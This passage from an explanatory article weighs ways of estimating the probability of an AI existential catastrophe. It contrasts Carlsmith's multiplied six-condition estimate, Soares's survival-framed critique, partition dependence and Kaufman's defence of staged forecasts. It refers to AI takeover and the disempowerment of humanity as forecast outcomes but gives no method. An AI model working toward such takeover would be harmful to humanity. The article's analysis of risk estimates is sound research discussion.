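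The number of conditions is partly a matter of taste. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* discusses an argument with only two, that AI will become extremely powerful and that it will then destroy humanity. Assigning each a probability of 50% gives an overall estimate of 25%.

The effect of splitting a forecast into steps resembles partition dependence, the tendency for probability estimates to depend on how the possibilities are divided. If catastrophe requires six conditions, there are seven possible outcomes, because the first failure can occur at any of the six or all six can hold. A person who knew nothing about the subject and saw all seven outcomes in one list would give each an equal share, so catastrophe would get 14.3%. The same person answering six yes-or-no questions in turn would give each condition 50%, and multiplying these gives catastrophe 1.6%.

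However, a mild pull toward 50% would hardly have affected Carlsmith's result. In the weighted-average model, his answer of 95% means that the weight on equal shares is at most 0.1. Removing a pull of that size from all six answers changes his product only from 5.1% to 5.6%, because the four answers above 50% rise while the two at 40% fall. For a figure like Soares's to be right, Carlsmith would have to be badly wrong about several conditions, so their disagreement is more about AI than about arithmetic.

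He also tried a version with three conditions, to which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of steps didn't matter, because he already knew the first answer and was trying to be consistent.

A chain of steps also leaves out catastrophes that skip one of the steps. Carlsmith calls his total a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for cases that don't meet one of his conditions, such as someone building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. One of his reviewers, the forecaster Eli Lifland, put the probability of all six conditions holding at 30% and that of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35% to 40%. In reply to Soares, Carlsmith argued that the omitted routes can't account for most of the risk, since nearly every AI takeover scenario includes a trillion dollars of damage and the disempowerment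 of humanity.

Soares raised a harder problem by listing conditions for survival instead of catastrophe. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers are competent and careful. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% seem moderate, but they multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival and therefore a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Carlsmith correctly replied that survival doesn't strictly require all three, but the same objection applies to his own list of conditions for catastrophe. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which outcome is treated as needing a chain of conditions. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* uses Carlsmith's report and a later essay by Soares to illustrate the two approaches.

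### How a single story can overstate the risk

Asking for one number has the opposite danger. A story can sound plausible as a whole even though it requires many separate things to go wrong, and a person who judges only how plausible it sounds may not notice how many. Carlsmith warns that direct forecasts and short arguments can hide conditions in this way. In his reply to Soares, he gives a comic example of a prediction for which everyone should multiply the probabilities of the steps: that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you.

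The higher answers to ESPAI's question about an inability to control AI suggest that this danger is real for AI researchers too.

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Jeff Kaufman defends the method more generally. Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them, an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that going through the steps helps people avoid excessive optimism about plans. Businesses also use the method to predict how many website visitors will buy something, and he says it works much better than guessing the final share.

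Those businesses can measure how many people get past each step, which nobody can do for an AI catastrophe. Kaufman concedes that it is hard to fully imagine the world after several surprising things have already happened. He also found a mistake in his first cryonics estimate, which included so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. An "other" category that adds little risk at one step can account for most of the total when it is repeated at every step.

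Both sides rely on a few examples. One failed election forecast doesn't show that chained estimates are usually too low, and Kaufman asked readers for more cases, including successes.

### Comparing direct and multiplied estimates

A person's direct estimate for "all six conditions hold" should equal the product of that person's six conditional probabilities. If it doesn't, at least one of the seven numbers is wrong. A direct estimate for "an AI catastrophe happens" can reasonably be higher than the product, because it includes other routes to catastrophe.

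The comparison can't show which number to correct. In the following example, a person gives equal shares a weight of 0.2 and judges six conditions that have the same conditional probability.

| Unbiased probability of each condition | Unbiased product | Product of the person's six answers | Person's direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 73.5% | 40.5% | 68.8% |
| 40% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 10.3% |

The direct answer is higher than the multiplied one in both rows. In the first row, it is much closer to the unbiased figure, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. In the second row, it is about 25 times too high, so multiplying is the better method. The gap between the superforecasters' 1% and 0.2% is consistent with either row. A weight of only 0.016 on equal shares would turn a belief of 0.2% into an answer of 1%.

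Agreement between the two numbers is no more conclusive. The eight reviewers whose totals matched their products probably made only one set of judgments, and people who dislike the product they calculate can adjust their estimates for the steps.

In its survey, Good Judgment asked the superforecasters whether their multiplied estimate differed from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. Answers from individuals are better evidence than a comparison of medians, but these people had already seen the six conditions. A cleaner test would have a random half of the forecasters give their direct estimate before seeing the list. To find out which method is more accurate, researchers would need to compare both sets of estimates with what happened in enough chains of events that finish within a year or two, such as court cases or product launches.
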